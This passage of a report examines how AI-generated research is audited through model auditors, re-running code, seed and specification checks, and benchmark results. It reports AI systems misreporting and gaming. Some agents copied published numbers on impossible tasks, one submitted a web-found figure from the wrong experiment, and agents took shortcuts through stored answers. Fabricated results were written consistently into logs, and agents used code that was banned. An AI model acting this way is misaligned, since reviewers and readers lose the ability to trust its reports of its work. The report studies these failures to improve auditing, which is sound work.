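| Rule-based program | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, four readings | 65 | 4 |
| Both together | 112 | 4 |

The rule-based program did better on faults that can be defined by a rule, such as duplicated rows and −999 used for missing data. The model helped by comparing columns. It flagged 20 faulty tables that the program had missed and correctly identified the fault in 18 of them, either mixed units or two swapped columns. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Dong had converted the average to another unit.

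In 20 tables, Dong shuffled some of the values in the target column, which holds the quantity a study would try to predict. Both methods missed all 20. Each value in these tables is plausible, and only its relationship to the other columns is wrong. A statistical test of that relationship might reveal the fault, but it would require running an analysis. The model also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which ordinary code finds instantly.

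Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model that wrote the programs in Dong's other studies, was useless for this job. It flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of these cases, its output contradicted the file, for example by giving the wrong number of rows.

### Reading code, and why recall needs a second number

For scientific code, Dong used programs that Haiku had written for SciCode, each for one step of a larger research problem. Based on the benchmark's tests, 81 were faulty and 150 were correct. The auditor, again GPT-5.6 Terra, read the code and the instructions eight times without seeing any tests.

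At first, the instructions opened with the whole research problem. The auditor flagged 87.7 percent of the faulty programs, but also 68.7 percent of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to make clear that the step was the task, and left the programs unchanged. With the new instructions, the auditor flagged 72.8 percent of the faulty programs and 36.0 percent of the correct ones.

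The auditor's recall fell after its instructions were rewritten, but it got better at telling faulty work from sound work. Under the original instructions, it flagged faulty work 19 points more often than sound work, and after the rewrite that gap was almost 37 points. The gap matters more than recall alone, because a program that flags 70 percent of everything at random will also catch about 70 percent of the faults.

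The second set of experiments used short general-purpose Python functions written by Haiku. Dong kept 110 that passed the tests Haiku could see but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. The faults were harder to find than average because the visible tests had already removed the easy ones. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7 percent of the faults. Eight readings together caught 30.0 percent and flagged 16.0 percent of the correct functions. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points of recall, with no sign of a plateau. Twenty readings spread over three models raised recall to 48.2 percent and false flags to 36.0 percent.

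The last column of this table shows what these rates would mean for an auditor with 100 programs, 20 of them faulty:

| Test | Recall | False-flag rate | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, original instructions, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 24% |
| Scientific code, rewritten instructions, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 34% |
| Scientific code, rewritten instructions, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 44% |
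| General code, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 32% |
| General code, twenty readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 25% |

Repeated reading is a poor tradeoff on the scientific code, where seven more readings raised recall by 11 points and false flags by 16. On the general code, recall rose by about 1.7 points for each extra point of false flags. Whether another reading is worthwhile depends on how long a person takes to dismiss a false flag and how much harm a missed fault would do.

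Changing the rule for counting flags can reverse a comparison between two auditors. Dong's main rule counts a program as flagged only if the auditor grades some finding serious enough to block it. Under that rule, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 4 of the 110 faulty functions in eight readings, against 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When Dong counted any finding at all, Sonnet flagged 59.1 percent and Terra 34.5 percent, so Sonnet was noticing problems in more functions but rarely grading them serious enough to block. Its false-flag rate also rose, from 3.3 to 34.0 percent. The software used different sampling settings for the two models, so the comparison is unsuitable for ranking them.

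The wording of the auditor's instructions also matters. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover. In a separate set of 56 faulty functions, the number flagged rose from 10 to 25. The share of correct functions flagged also seemed to rise, by about 12 percentage points, though the sample was too small to be sure. The extra flags did not measurably improve the code when the model that wrote it made revisions.

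An auditor can flag faulty code without finding the fault. Dong kept the text of the findings from one reading of the 110 faulty functions. The auditor commented on nine of them and described the behaviour that failed in only five to seven, depending on how two raters' judgements are combined. A flag raised for the wrong reason can still block a faulty paper, but it doesn't help the author repair it.

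Some of the misses aren't the auditor's fault. Fifty-seven of the functions were never flagged by any of three models, and two model raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task did not settle what the correct output should be. The hidden tests accepted only one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Papers that leave out a detail of the method create the same problem, because a reader can't tell whether the code departs from a plan the paper never states.

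### How far Dong's figures carry

Dong, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. An AI agent built on Claude designed the studies, ran them and wrote them up under Dong's direction. No person rated anything. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report, although it was also one of the auditors the project evaluated. Dong discloses all of this. The project also registered its hypotheses before every study that called a model, and it reports the hypotheses that failed.

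Consistency checks can miss an error that is the same in every condition. In one study, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times, and the automated checks all passed because they only confirmed that the code was identical under every condition. The agent eventually noticed that a program on its screen gave an answer the tests were supposed to have rejected.

The faults in the results and data studies were planted, and planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones. When Dong inserted faults into working general-purpose functions, the auditor flagged 90 of 92, compared with 33 of the 110 natural faults. The two groups contained different problems, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a model would catch 23 of every 25 fabrications in real papers.

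The code studies used natural faults, but their labels depend on the benchmark. An expert audit of SciCode that Dong cites found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the "faulty" programs may be fine. The broad pattern seems more reliable than any of the percentages, because comparing records cannot reveal an error they share.

### What the paper alone reveals

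Dong's auditors had code to read, while many reviewers have only the manuscript. Dong cites scores from SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues that tests whether models can find manuscript errors serious enough to warrant a published correction. No model found more than 21.1 percent of these errors or had precision above 6.1 percent. At that precision, about one reported error in 16 matches a known one. Some of the others could be real but unrecorded errors, but an author would still have to check all 16. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors, so a second run that finds nothing isn't good evidence that the first was wrong.

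SPOT's scores are more than a year old, and current models may well do better. Human reviewers missed most of the planted errors in the medical trials, so a model could miss many errors and still match them.

A reader with both the paper and the code can also check whether they agree. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) built SciCoQA to test whether models detect such discrepancies, and Dong reports that the best models detected 46.7 percent of the real ones. If the judges in Google's audit missed a similar share, the true number of mismatches would be higher than the 26 they found in 60 papers.

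Such discrepancies can come from small edits. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which the AI Scientist planned to test a method with several settings for cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and holds out each one in turn. While fixing bugs, the system changed the code to use only one setting. The paper still described them all. Nothing in the paper looks wrong, but a reader can find the discrepancy by comparing the paper's description with the loop in the code.

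Luo and colleagues measured how much run logs and code help in detecting flaws. For each of four flaws, they built a set of 200 AI-generated projects, half of which contained the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, run logs and code together.

| Flaw | Recall, paper alone | False flags, paper alone | Recall, all files | False flags, all files |
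|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| After-the-fact selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper, and it flagged data leakage more often in papers without leakage than in papers with it. When it had all the files, it got better at detecting every type of flaw, most of all leakage, because the code shows how the program divides its data. The logs matter more for detecting after-the-fact selection, since they list the runs that the paper leaves out.

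Even so, the model flags 30 percent of sound projects in the better condition. If a fifth of all projects had a given flaw, about 40 percent of the flags for it would be right. The task was also easier than a real audit. The model received separate instructions for each flaw, so it knew what to look for. Luo and colleagues planted the leakage and some other flaws themselves, and they edited the logs to match the leakage, so the logs recorded it accurately. They gave the model the logs and code together, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

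### Handing over the logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript. The case for this is strong because, without those files, a model auditor does little better than chance at detecting some of the most damaging flaws, and number tracing is impossible. An AI research system can save its logs automatically, so the requirement adds little work for its operator. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined did not release such records, so the requirement would change current practice.

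The logs need to cover every run, including crashes and abandoned variants, because those runs can reveal after-the-fact selection. Each run needs an identifier that the results file and the paper can cite. An auditor also has to know which version of the files a verdict applies to. When work passes, CrossAudit issues a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact version of the files and of the auditor's instructions.

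Number tracing can catch a model that misreports a result if the software that executes the code records the output directly, because the reported number won't match the log. But a model that writes or edits the log itself can put the same wrong number in all three places, as in the 25 fabrications that Dong's tracing passed.

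## What does re-running the code establish?

Re-running the supplied code gives an auditor a number that doesn't come from the log, the result file or the paper, so the auditor can catch a false figure that appears in all three. If the new number matches the reported one, the auditor knows that this code, with this data and these settings, produces roughly the reported result. To find out how much the result depends on the settings, the auditor needs more runs, with a setting changed each time.

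### From a clean machine to a comparison

Re-execution should start on a machine that has never run the study. The original computer may hold a package or data file that the code needs but the bundle lacks, so the code may run there and fail elsewhere. In *ReproBridge*, five people re-ran experiments, each on a separate server with a fresh copy of the same fixed version of the code. They could not reuse one another's scripts or measurements.

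Moving stored results out of the way before re-running the code also helps, because an auditor who reads the answer from an existing file has only compared the paper with its own output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 45 tasks in a well-known test of re-execution allowed shortcuts such as this.

The next step is to install the outside software the code depends on, in versions that work together. Many attempts stall here. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) lists missing packages, file paths that exist only on the authors' computers, and clashes between software versions. A small repair is often enough. In one of the tasks that Nadgir and colleagues studied, a program crashed because its folder path exceeded the 108 bytes that the operating system allows for a certain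 kind of connection. Agents got it working by loading the data in one process instead of 16 parallel ones, which did not change the method.

Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly succeeded in 95 percent of 269 cases. Those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own succeeded in 68 percent of 59 cases. The gap was just as wide on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain it. Even if a rewrite gives the right number, an auditor can't use it to test the supplied code.

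A substitute can also run without errors and still be the wrong software. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, used an agent to repeat published experiments on BBR, a family of methods for controlling network traffic. The data they stored as BBRv2 came from a system running its successor, BBRv3. They disclosed this and did not count the runs as direct evidence about BBRv2. To guard against such mix-ups, the agent drafts a plan listing the machines, software, steps, data and expected outputs before it writes any code, and a researcher corrects the plan.

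During the run, the auditor should save each command with its raw output and note anything cut short to save time. The auditor then compares the output with the values reported in the paper. The *ReproBridge* protocol requires a link between the reported value and the computation that produced it, so a run doesn't count as a success just because it finishes without an error or produces a number that looks close. If the paper is ambiguous, the auditor has to write down the ambiguity instead of picking the reading that gives the best match.

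### How close is close enough?

Re-running code often cannot reproduce a score exactly. Different processors can round numbers differently, some programs make random choices without a fixed seed, and some scores include the program's running time. In Google's 75-paper audit, unseeded randomness alone changed scores on the transaction-scheduling task by 2 to 3 percent.

To allow for this, Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and accepted a gap between paper and re-run of up to

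max(1%, 3σ ÷ |mean|)

where σ is the standard deviation of the re-run scores. If the score barely varies, the limit is 1 percent. If it varies more, the limit is three standard deviations, expressed as a share of the mean.

One AI Scientist v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but re-running its code gave 22.79, a gap of 2.60, or 11.4 percent. To pass, the paper needed a gap of no more than three standard deviations, which would require a standard deviation of at least 0.87. The actual standard deviation was far smaller, so the paper failed.

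Verdicts on borderline cases are less reliable. The paper about the invented STAR scheduler reported 3,311 against a re-run average of 3,214, a gap of 3.0 percent, and narrowly failed. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so five more runs could have changed that verdict. The rule also allows larger overstatements when a program's results are noisier. If the standard deviation is 5 percent of the mean, a paper can overstate its score by 15 percent and still pass.

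A tolerance should also be smaller than the effect the paper claims. In the invented document-sorting study, the new program scores 84.2 percent and the old one 81.0. With a 5 percent tolerance, any re-run score above 80.0 would count as a match, even one lower than the old program's. A 1 percent tolerance raises the minimum to about 83.4, which preserves most of the new program's lead.

Sometimes the numbers can't match because the equipment is different. Thareja and colleagues re-ran a study of how molecular simulations speed up as processors are added, but the original used graphics processors and they had only ordinary processors. They therefore compared conclusions, rating each as supported, partly supported or not supported, and found that those about scaling held. In one of the network studies, 1,273 new runs gave a result in the same direction as the original, but with larger differences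 in several conditions. Comparing conclusions makes sense in such cases, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement, so an audit report should give the numbers as well.

### What a match leaves open

If re-running the code reproduces the reported number, it's unlikely that someone mistyped the number, took it from another run or made it up. A match also shows that the bundle contains enough to run the code. But it can't rule out leaked test data, a wrong formula, an exploit of the scoring program or a reported method that the code doesn't contain.

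What a re-run establishes also depends on how much of the study the auditor re-ran. In an audit at a machine-learning conference, one paper came with instructions to run a script that assembled a table from saved results. Three agents followed them. A fourth, which was not given the instructions, traced the values back to the datasets and recalculated them. They matched the table, but the agent noticed that the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The other three had also reproduced the table in some sense, but they had not looked far enough back to find this problem.

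A mismatch needs investigation too. Some of the AI Scientist v2 programs skipped their tuning step in the auditors' environment, and one of these scored 22.34, which is 15 percent below the 26.26 it scored with tuning.

### How well do agents do this work?

CORE-Bench, released in 2024, was one of the first tests of whether agents can re-run published research. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), it has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, and the papers came from a platform whose projects were already reproducible. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short description, and must install everything itself.

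The best agent scored 19 percent at that level in 2024, according to Alizadeh and colleagues. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a cost of $73 for 45 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51.1 percent. By 2026, the top scores were near the maximum, and Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs to interpret them. Besides the 20 tasks with shortcuts, they found 15 with errors, including wrong answers in the answer key. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100 percent and several others scored 97.4 percent.

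How many tasks a model solves depends heavily on the software that connects it to the computer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3 percent of the corrected tasks with the agent software built for CORE-Bench and 94.9 percent with OpenAI's Codex. In one failed task, the links to the data were broken. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment.

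Alizadeh and colleagues built a harder test for social science, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks from 54 papers. They removed titles and authors' names, and kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. These are the average results over three runs of each agent:

| Measure | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
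|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

These rates measure how well the agents perform, not how often social science results reproduce, because the benchmark leaves out most code that doesn't work. They also aren't a reliable ranking of the agents. Codex with the same model solved 97.4 percent of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, so the materials and set-up seem to matter as much as the model.

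The last two rows matter most for auditors. Giving the agents the original paper slightly improved their overall scores, but on impossible tasks they sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't run the analysis, which in an audit would confirm a result nobody had checked.

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to those in the original paper. Claude Code then recognized impossible tasks 70.0 percent of the time, and Codex 60.0 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues present both as large drops, but they compare the Claude Code figure with runs in which the agent had no access to the original paper. Compared with runs that included the paper, only Codex got worse, and even that result is tentative because there were only ten tasks with three runs each. To avoid both problems, the agent that runs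 the code shouldn't see the original results, and an ordinary program can make the comparison afterwards.

Judging a whole paper is harder than extracting a number. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) gave agents 112 social science papers with their code and data and asked them to grade each paper's reproducibility on a four-point scale. The best agent chose the right grade 36.6 percent of the time. *PaperRepro* (2026) lists 21.4 percent for the CORE-Bench agent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing randomly among four grades. Those agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

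Agents also judge their own work poorly. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five versions of Codex how confident they were in their answers, their stated confidence averaged 32 percent, although 93 percent of the answers were right. It was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so an auditor can't use it to decide which answers to recheck.

Agents do save time. In the same paper, five people with data science degrees tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with Codex. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with Codex. Five of the 25 solo attempts hit the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 attempts with Codex did. In 19 of the attempts with Codex, the agent needed no help. There was no answer key, so the experiment couldn't show whether the results were correct.

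### A conference tries it on 36 papers

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes an audit of every accepted paper at STAI-X 2026. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

Authors first filled in a checklist with a row for each figure or table of results in the main text. In each row, they gave the command that produces the result, the expected output and running time, and how much of the result the supplied files could reproduce. One agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result, and a second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. Human reviewers had to approve each request to the authors before it was sent.

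| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Author checklist | 36 papers with 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables) |
| First agent run | 48 results produced fresh output and 85 did not |
| Agent's judgement | 20 results needed action from the authors: 17 without fresh output and 3 with it |
| Human approval | 20 requests, sent to the authors of 10 papers |
| Authors' repairs | All 10 teams changed their code, and 2 also revised the paper |
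| Second agent run | The agent recommended closing 15 requests and keeping 5 open |
| Final human decision | All 20 closed, including 3 after further explanation from authors |

Re-running the code produced fresh output for only about a third of the results, and some of that output came from reduced versions of the experiments. Most of the failures weren't the authors' fault. Many experiments would have taken longer than the audit allowed, and some authors had declared that they could share only part of the data. Missing code was a reason for 14 of the 20 requests, nine of them from one paper.

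A request could be closed without anyone reproducing the result. In six cases, the agent recommended closure because the missing code had arrived, although nobody had run the full experiment. Human reviewers corrected the agent in one of the five cases it recommended keeping open, because the calculation it had reported missing was elsewhere in the files.

The checklist affected the verdicts. The organisers re-audited the ten papers three times with completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Of 39 results, the agent requested action on 22, 25 and 21 with the completed checklists, and on 28, 29 and 27 with the blank ones. Some of the extra requests were probably unnecessary, because the authors had already explained the limitation. But these runs also produced the threshold incident, in which the checklist steered the agents away from a real discrepancy. This risk is greater if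 an AI research system fills in the checklist, since it could direct the auditor to the parts that work. One answer is to run some audits with the checklist and some without.

The audit doesn't measure recall or the false-flag rate, because nobody independently established which of the 133 results were faulty. The varying counts also show that a single agent run doesn't give a stable assessment.

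### Fresh seeds and the best of twenty

The paper that reported 25.39 failed re-execution because its submitted code wasn't the version that had produced that score. It would have passed if the system had submitted the lucky version with its seed, so a robustness check is needed to catch that kind of selection.

Suppose the new document-sorting program is really no better than the old one. Its accuracy averages 81.0 percent over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points from one seed to another. The system trains it with 20 seeds and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that all 20 are below a given value x (in standard deviations above the mean) is Φ(x)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that one of them is. The average of the highest score is then

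∫ x · 20φ(x)Φ(x)¹⁹ dx ≈ 1.87

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. The best run will therefore score about 81.0 + 1.87 × 1.7, or 84.2 percent. The whole 3.2-point lead comes from reporting the best run.

| Runs tried | Average inflation, in standard deviations | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.2 |
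| 100 | 2.51 | 4.3 |

Re-running the winning seed gives 84.2 again. If the auditor picks ten new seeds, the average will be near 81.0, with a standard error of 1.7 ÷ √10, or about 0.5 points. The reported score would be about six standard errors above that average, which is hard to explain by chance. The auditor should also run the old program on ten new seeds, because comparing one program's best run with another's only run is unfair even if both scores are real.

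Fresh seeds won't always be enough. If the 20 variants have different settings, the winner may suit the documents in the test set, and it could keep that advantage when retrained. The auditor then needs a large held-out test set that played no part in choosing the winner. At 81 percent accuracy, chance moves a score by about 1.2 points on 1,000 documents but only 0.4 on 10,000. If the original study set no documents aside, the auditor has to collect some, and the check becomes a new-data replication.

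The figure of 1.87 assumes that the variants are equally good and that their scores vary independently. Luck inflates the winner's score less when variants share most of their errors, and a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of scores halves the inflation. If some variants are better than others, part of the winner's lead will remain on the new test. In either case, the auditor needs to know how many variants the system tried. Ding and colleagues record seven things about each research system, including disclosure of how results were selected.

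Seeds can matter a great deal in AI-generated research. Google's ScientistOne wrote three papers on the same task from different seeds, and an automated reviewer scored them 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Someone who saw only the paper that scored 8 would have a very different impression of the system from someone who saw all three.

### Many defensible choices

Some decisions in an analysis have no single right answer, such as which cases to exclude or how to measure the outcome. In a multiverse analysis, an analyst runs every reasonable combination of these decisions, each called a specification, and sees how often the conclusion holds. This is slow when people do it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a finance study in which 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses, which took about 27 person-years.

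Gao and Xiao first repeated that design with 150 AI agents, using ten years of trading data for one investment fund. This took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of that spread arose because some agents measured the number of shares traded and others measured their dollar value, which are different questions. Among agents that chose the same measure, the span was at most 0.25 points.

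Showing the agents one another's best work made their estimates converge, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. They therefore designed a procedure that lists the choices openly. One agent lists the options for a published study, and another rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen a result. A third runs all the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks its work. They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in all, for tens of dollars per paper. Four of the ten show how much the results varied:

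| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and statistically significant | Choice that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Which control variables to include |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to group observations when calculating uncertainty |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether to compare against groups that had already received the treatment |
| J | 93% | 47% | A placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none |

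The direction of the effects mostly held across the ten papers, but their statistical significance often didn't. In five, the published text claimed robustness that the paper's own data didn't support.

Hullman's warning against reading such shares as the chance that a claim is true applies here too, because the share depends on which options the analyst lists. If a conclusion holds with one of two outcome measures and fails with the other, regardless of the other analysis choices, it holds in half the specifications. Adding a third measure with which it also fails lowers the share to a third, although nothing about the world or the original study has changed.

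It is more useful to find the choice that overturns the result and ask which option is right. In paper C, the validating agent judged the original way of grouping observations invalid. If a company introduces a policy region by region, a thousand customers in one region aren't a thousand independent tests of it, and treating them that way makes the result look too certain. If the agent is right, the paper's claim of significance fails even if most specifications support it. If the options are equally defensible, as with the two measures of trading volume, the paper should state which one its claim depends on. When an estimate keeps its size but loses significance, the evidence for an effect is weaker than the paper claimed, but that isn't evidence of no effect.

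Deciding which options are defensible takes knowledge of the field, and agents often get it wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. Their agent changed one analytical choice at a time in 579 findings it had reproduced, and flagged 55 of them (9.5 percent) because a main conclusion seemed to depend on the choice. Experts reviewed ten of the flags, rejected nine, and wanted to look further into the tenth.

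Liu and colleagues conclude that these medical papers are fairly robust, unlike what others have found in social science. They may be right, but their methods differ too much from Gao and Xiao's to compare the results directly. Changing one choice at a time can miss problems that appear only in combination, and a changed conclusion is a stricter test than lost significance.

Repeating an analysis with the same model is a poor substitute for a list of choices. Gao and Xiao's agents explored a narrower range of methods than the human teams, and the two Claude models they used, Opus and Sonnet, each had consistent preferences. A model that audits its own study may well make the same choices again, in which case agreement would be weak evidence that the result is robust.

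## What do an independent rebuild and a new experiment add?

Re-execution and robustness checks start from the original program, so they can repeat its mistakes. An independent rebuild replaces the program, and a new-data replication also replaces the data. Success at either level is stronger evidence than rerunning the original program, but failure is harder to interpret.

### What a rebuild can expose

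Some coding errors produce the same wrong result every time anyone runs the code. For example, language models usually process several texts at once, and software pads the shorter ones with filler to make them all the same length. Suppose a text has 60 real words and 40 pieces of filler, and a model predicts half of the real words and all of the filler correctly. Its accuracy on the real words is 30/60, or 50 percent. If the evaluation code also counts the filler, it reports 70/100, or 70 percent, on every run. A programmer who writes a new evaluation from the paper's description will probably avoid this mistake and get 50 percent.

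Errors like this occur in published work. In the summer of 2026, volunteers with coding agents tried to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) lists two such errors among the confirmed problems. In one paper, padding distorted an evaluation. In another, the code used a different loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) from the one in the paper's theory. The volunteers could use the authors' code where it existed, so they may have found some of these problems by reading it.

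A rebuild also exposes details that the paper leaves out or gets wrong, because the rebuilder has to choose a value for every setting. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 machine-learning papers. For seven of them, a file released with the model gives a different setting from the text. Re-execution uses the setting in the file and may match the reported score, so nobody notices the mismatch. Someone rebuilding from the text uses the other setting and may get a different score. Even if the rebuild fails, a list of every guess the rebuilder made is useful to readers and easy for the authors to answer.

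Results can also depend on incidental implementation details, such as a library's default setting or the order in which a program reads its data. In the invented document-sorting study, the new program might lead by three points only because of how one library splits text into words. If the lead disappears when the rebuilder uses another library, the original number was real but the paper's explanation for it was wrong.

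All of this depends on the rebuilder not seeing the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) prohibited agents from using the original code and still found 10 violations in 646 runs. A model may also have seen a paper's code during training, although that is unlikely for a study that an AI system has only just finished.

Hiding the original result from the rebuilder is also safer, because a rebuilder who knows the target may keep adjusting an unclear setting until the number matches, then stop looking for mistakes. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) has 310 tasks from 100 papers in which the agent must regenerate a missing figure by running real experiments, and only the judge sees the original. Someone should also set the acceptable range in advance, as on Barnes's Regenerated step.

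### Why failure is ambiguous

A mismatch between the rebuild and the original can come from an error in the original, a vague paper or a mistake by the rebuilder. It can also come from chance if either side ran the experiment only once.

In the ICML effort, competent-looking attempts at the same paper sometimes disagreed. According to Abid, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23 percent of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11 percent of the total. Only papers with at least two attempts could have a conflict, so the rate among those papers is at least as high and probably higher. When people reviewed the claimed falsifications, some turned out to be wrong.

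Many attempts were also small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who signed up, which won't pay for training a large model. A method that works only at full scale may fail a small test even if the paper's claims about it are true.

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) describes eleven reproductions in which the coding agent Claude Code first reproduced a published result and then tried to improve on it. The other difficulties included original code that differed from the written method, and first rebuilds that did not match the reported values. One network-security paper relied on a proprietary simulator, so the agent wrote a substitute and calibrated it to approximate the original set-up. Such a substitute may be useful for further work, but if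 someone has adjusted it until it gives the published answer, it can't count as independent support for that answer. Suwannik did not audit the agent's code and describes the results as preliminary.

An auditor can usually narrow down the cause of a mismatch:

| Next step | Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an easier result from the same paper | It fails too | A mistake by the rebuilder, or a basic detail missing from the paper |
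| Ask the authors to fill the gaps, then try again | The results now match | The paper was vague |
| Run the old and new programs on the same small input and compare each step | They diverge at one step | An error in one of them at that step, which someone can find by reading it |
| Give the paper to a second rebuilder who has not seen the first attempt | The two rebuilds agree with each other but not with the paper | An error in the original, or a gap that both rebuilders filled in the same way |
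| The same | The two rebuilds disagree | A vague paper, or a mistake in at least one rebuild |
| Repeat both versions with several seeds | The ranges overlap | Chance |

The auditor has to save the finished rebuild before opening the original code. Comparing the two step by step afterwards is probably the most informative test, since it can find the exact line where the programs diverge. This comparison isn't possible when the original code was never released. With an AI research system, there may also be no author who can answer questions, though a full record of prompts and plans can sometimes supply the missing information.

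### PaperBench

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was an early large test of whether agents can rebuild machine-learning research. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agent gets each paper and clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code. Starace and colleagues then run that code on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed in.

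A language model grades the attempt against a list of requirements that each paper's authors helped to write, with 8,316 items across the 20 papers. Each item covers whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match. The items are weighted, and a PaperBench score is the weighted share that the attempt satisfies, not the share of papers that an agent reproduced. If writing the method correctly counts for half of a paper's score and matching its results for the other half, an agent with perfect code and no results gets 50 percent.

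The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

The human score is more useful here because skilled people with the authors' clarifications still met less than half of the weighted requirements in two days. An unfinished rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper. The agents also seem to have avoided the hard part, since their code ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours Starace and colleagues allowed.

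### RECLAIM

RECLAIM, from September 2026, separates rebuilding from easier tasks. Its 100 papers come from NeurIPS 2025, and Salunkhe and colleagues divided them by what the authors had released:

- Run: code, data and trained models are available, so the agent can re-execute the study.
- Retrain: the trained models are missing, so the agent has to train them.
- Reimplement: the code is missing, so the agent has to write it from the paper. This is the group that requires an independent rebuild.

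For each paper, the researchers chose one target number in advance, taken from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. In one case, the agent has to come within a set tolerance of 79.42 percent accuracy on a collection of satellite images. The agents are given the target number but have to work out the settings from the paper.

Claude Sonnet 5 audits each attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 10. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the command that produced it, and checks that the experiment used the right data and method. The scale grades the evidence from one attempt, not the original paper:

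| Score | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | The agent ran the right experiment and got the target number, with at most minor caveats |
| 6–7 | A partial result, such as the right experiment with an answer outside the tolerance |
| 2–5 | An honest attempt that failed, stopped early or measured something else |
| 1 | No real attempt, or too little evidence to grade |
| 0 | A breach of integrity, such as copying the number from the paper |

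Four agents made one attempt each at every paper. These are the shares that scored 8 or more:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | Mean score, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 3.51 |
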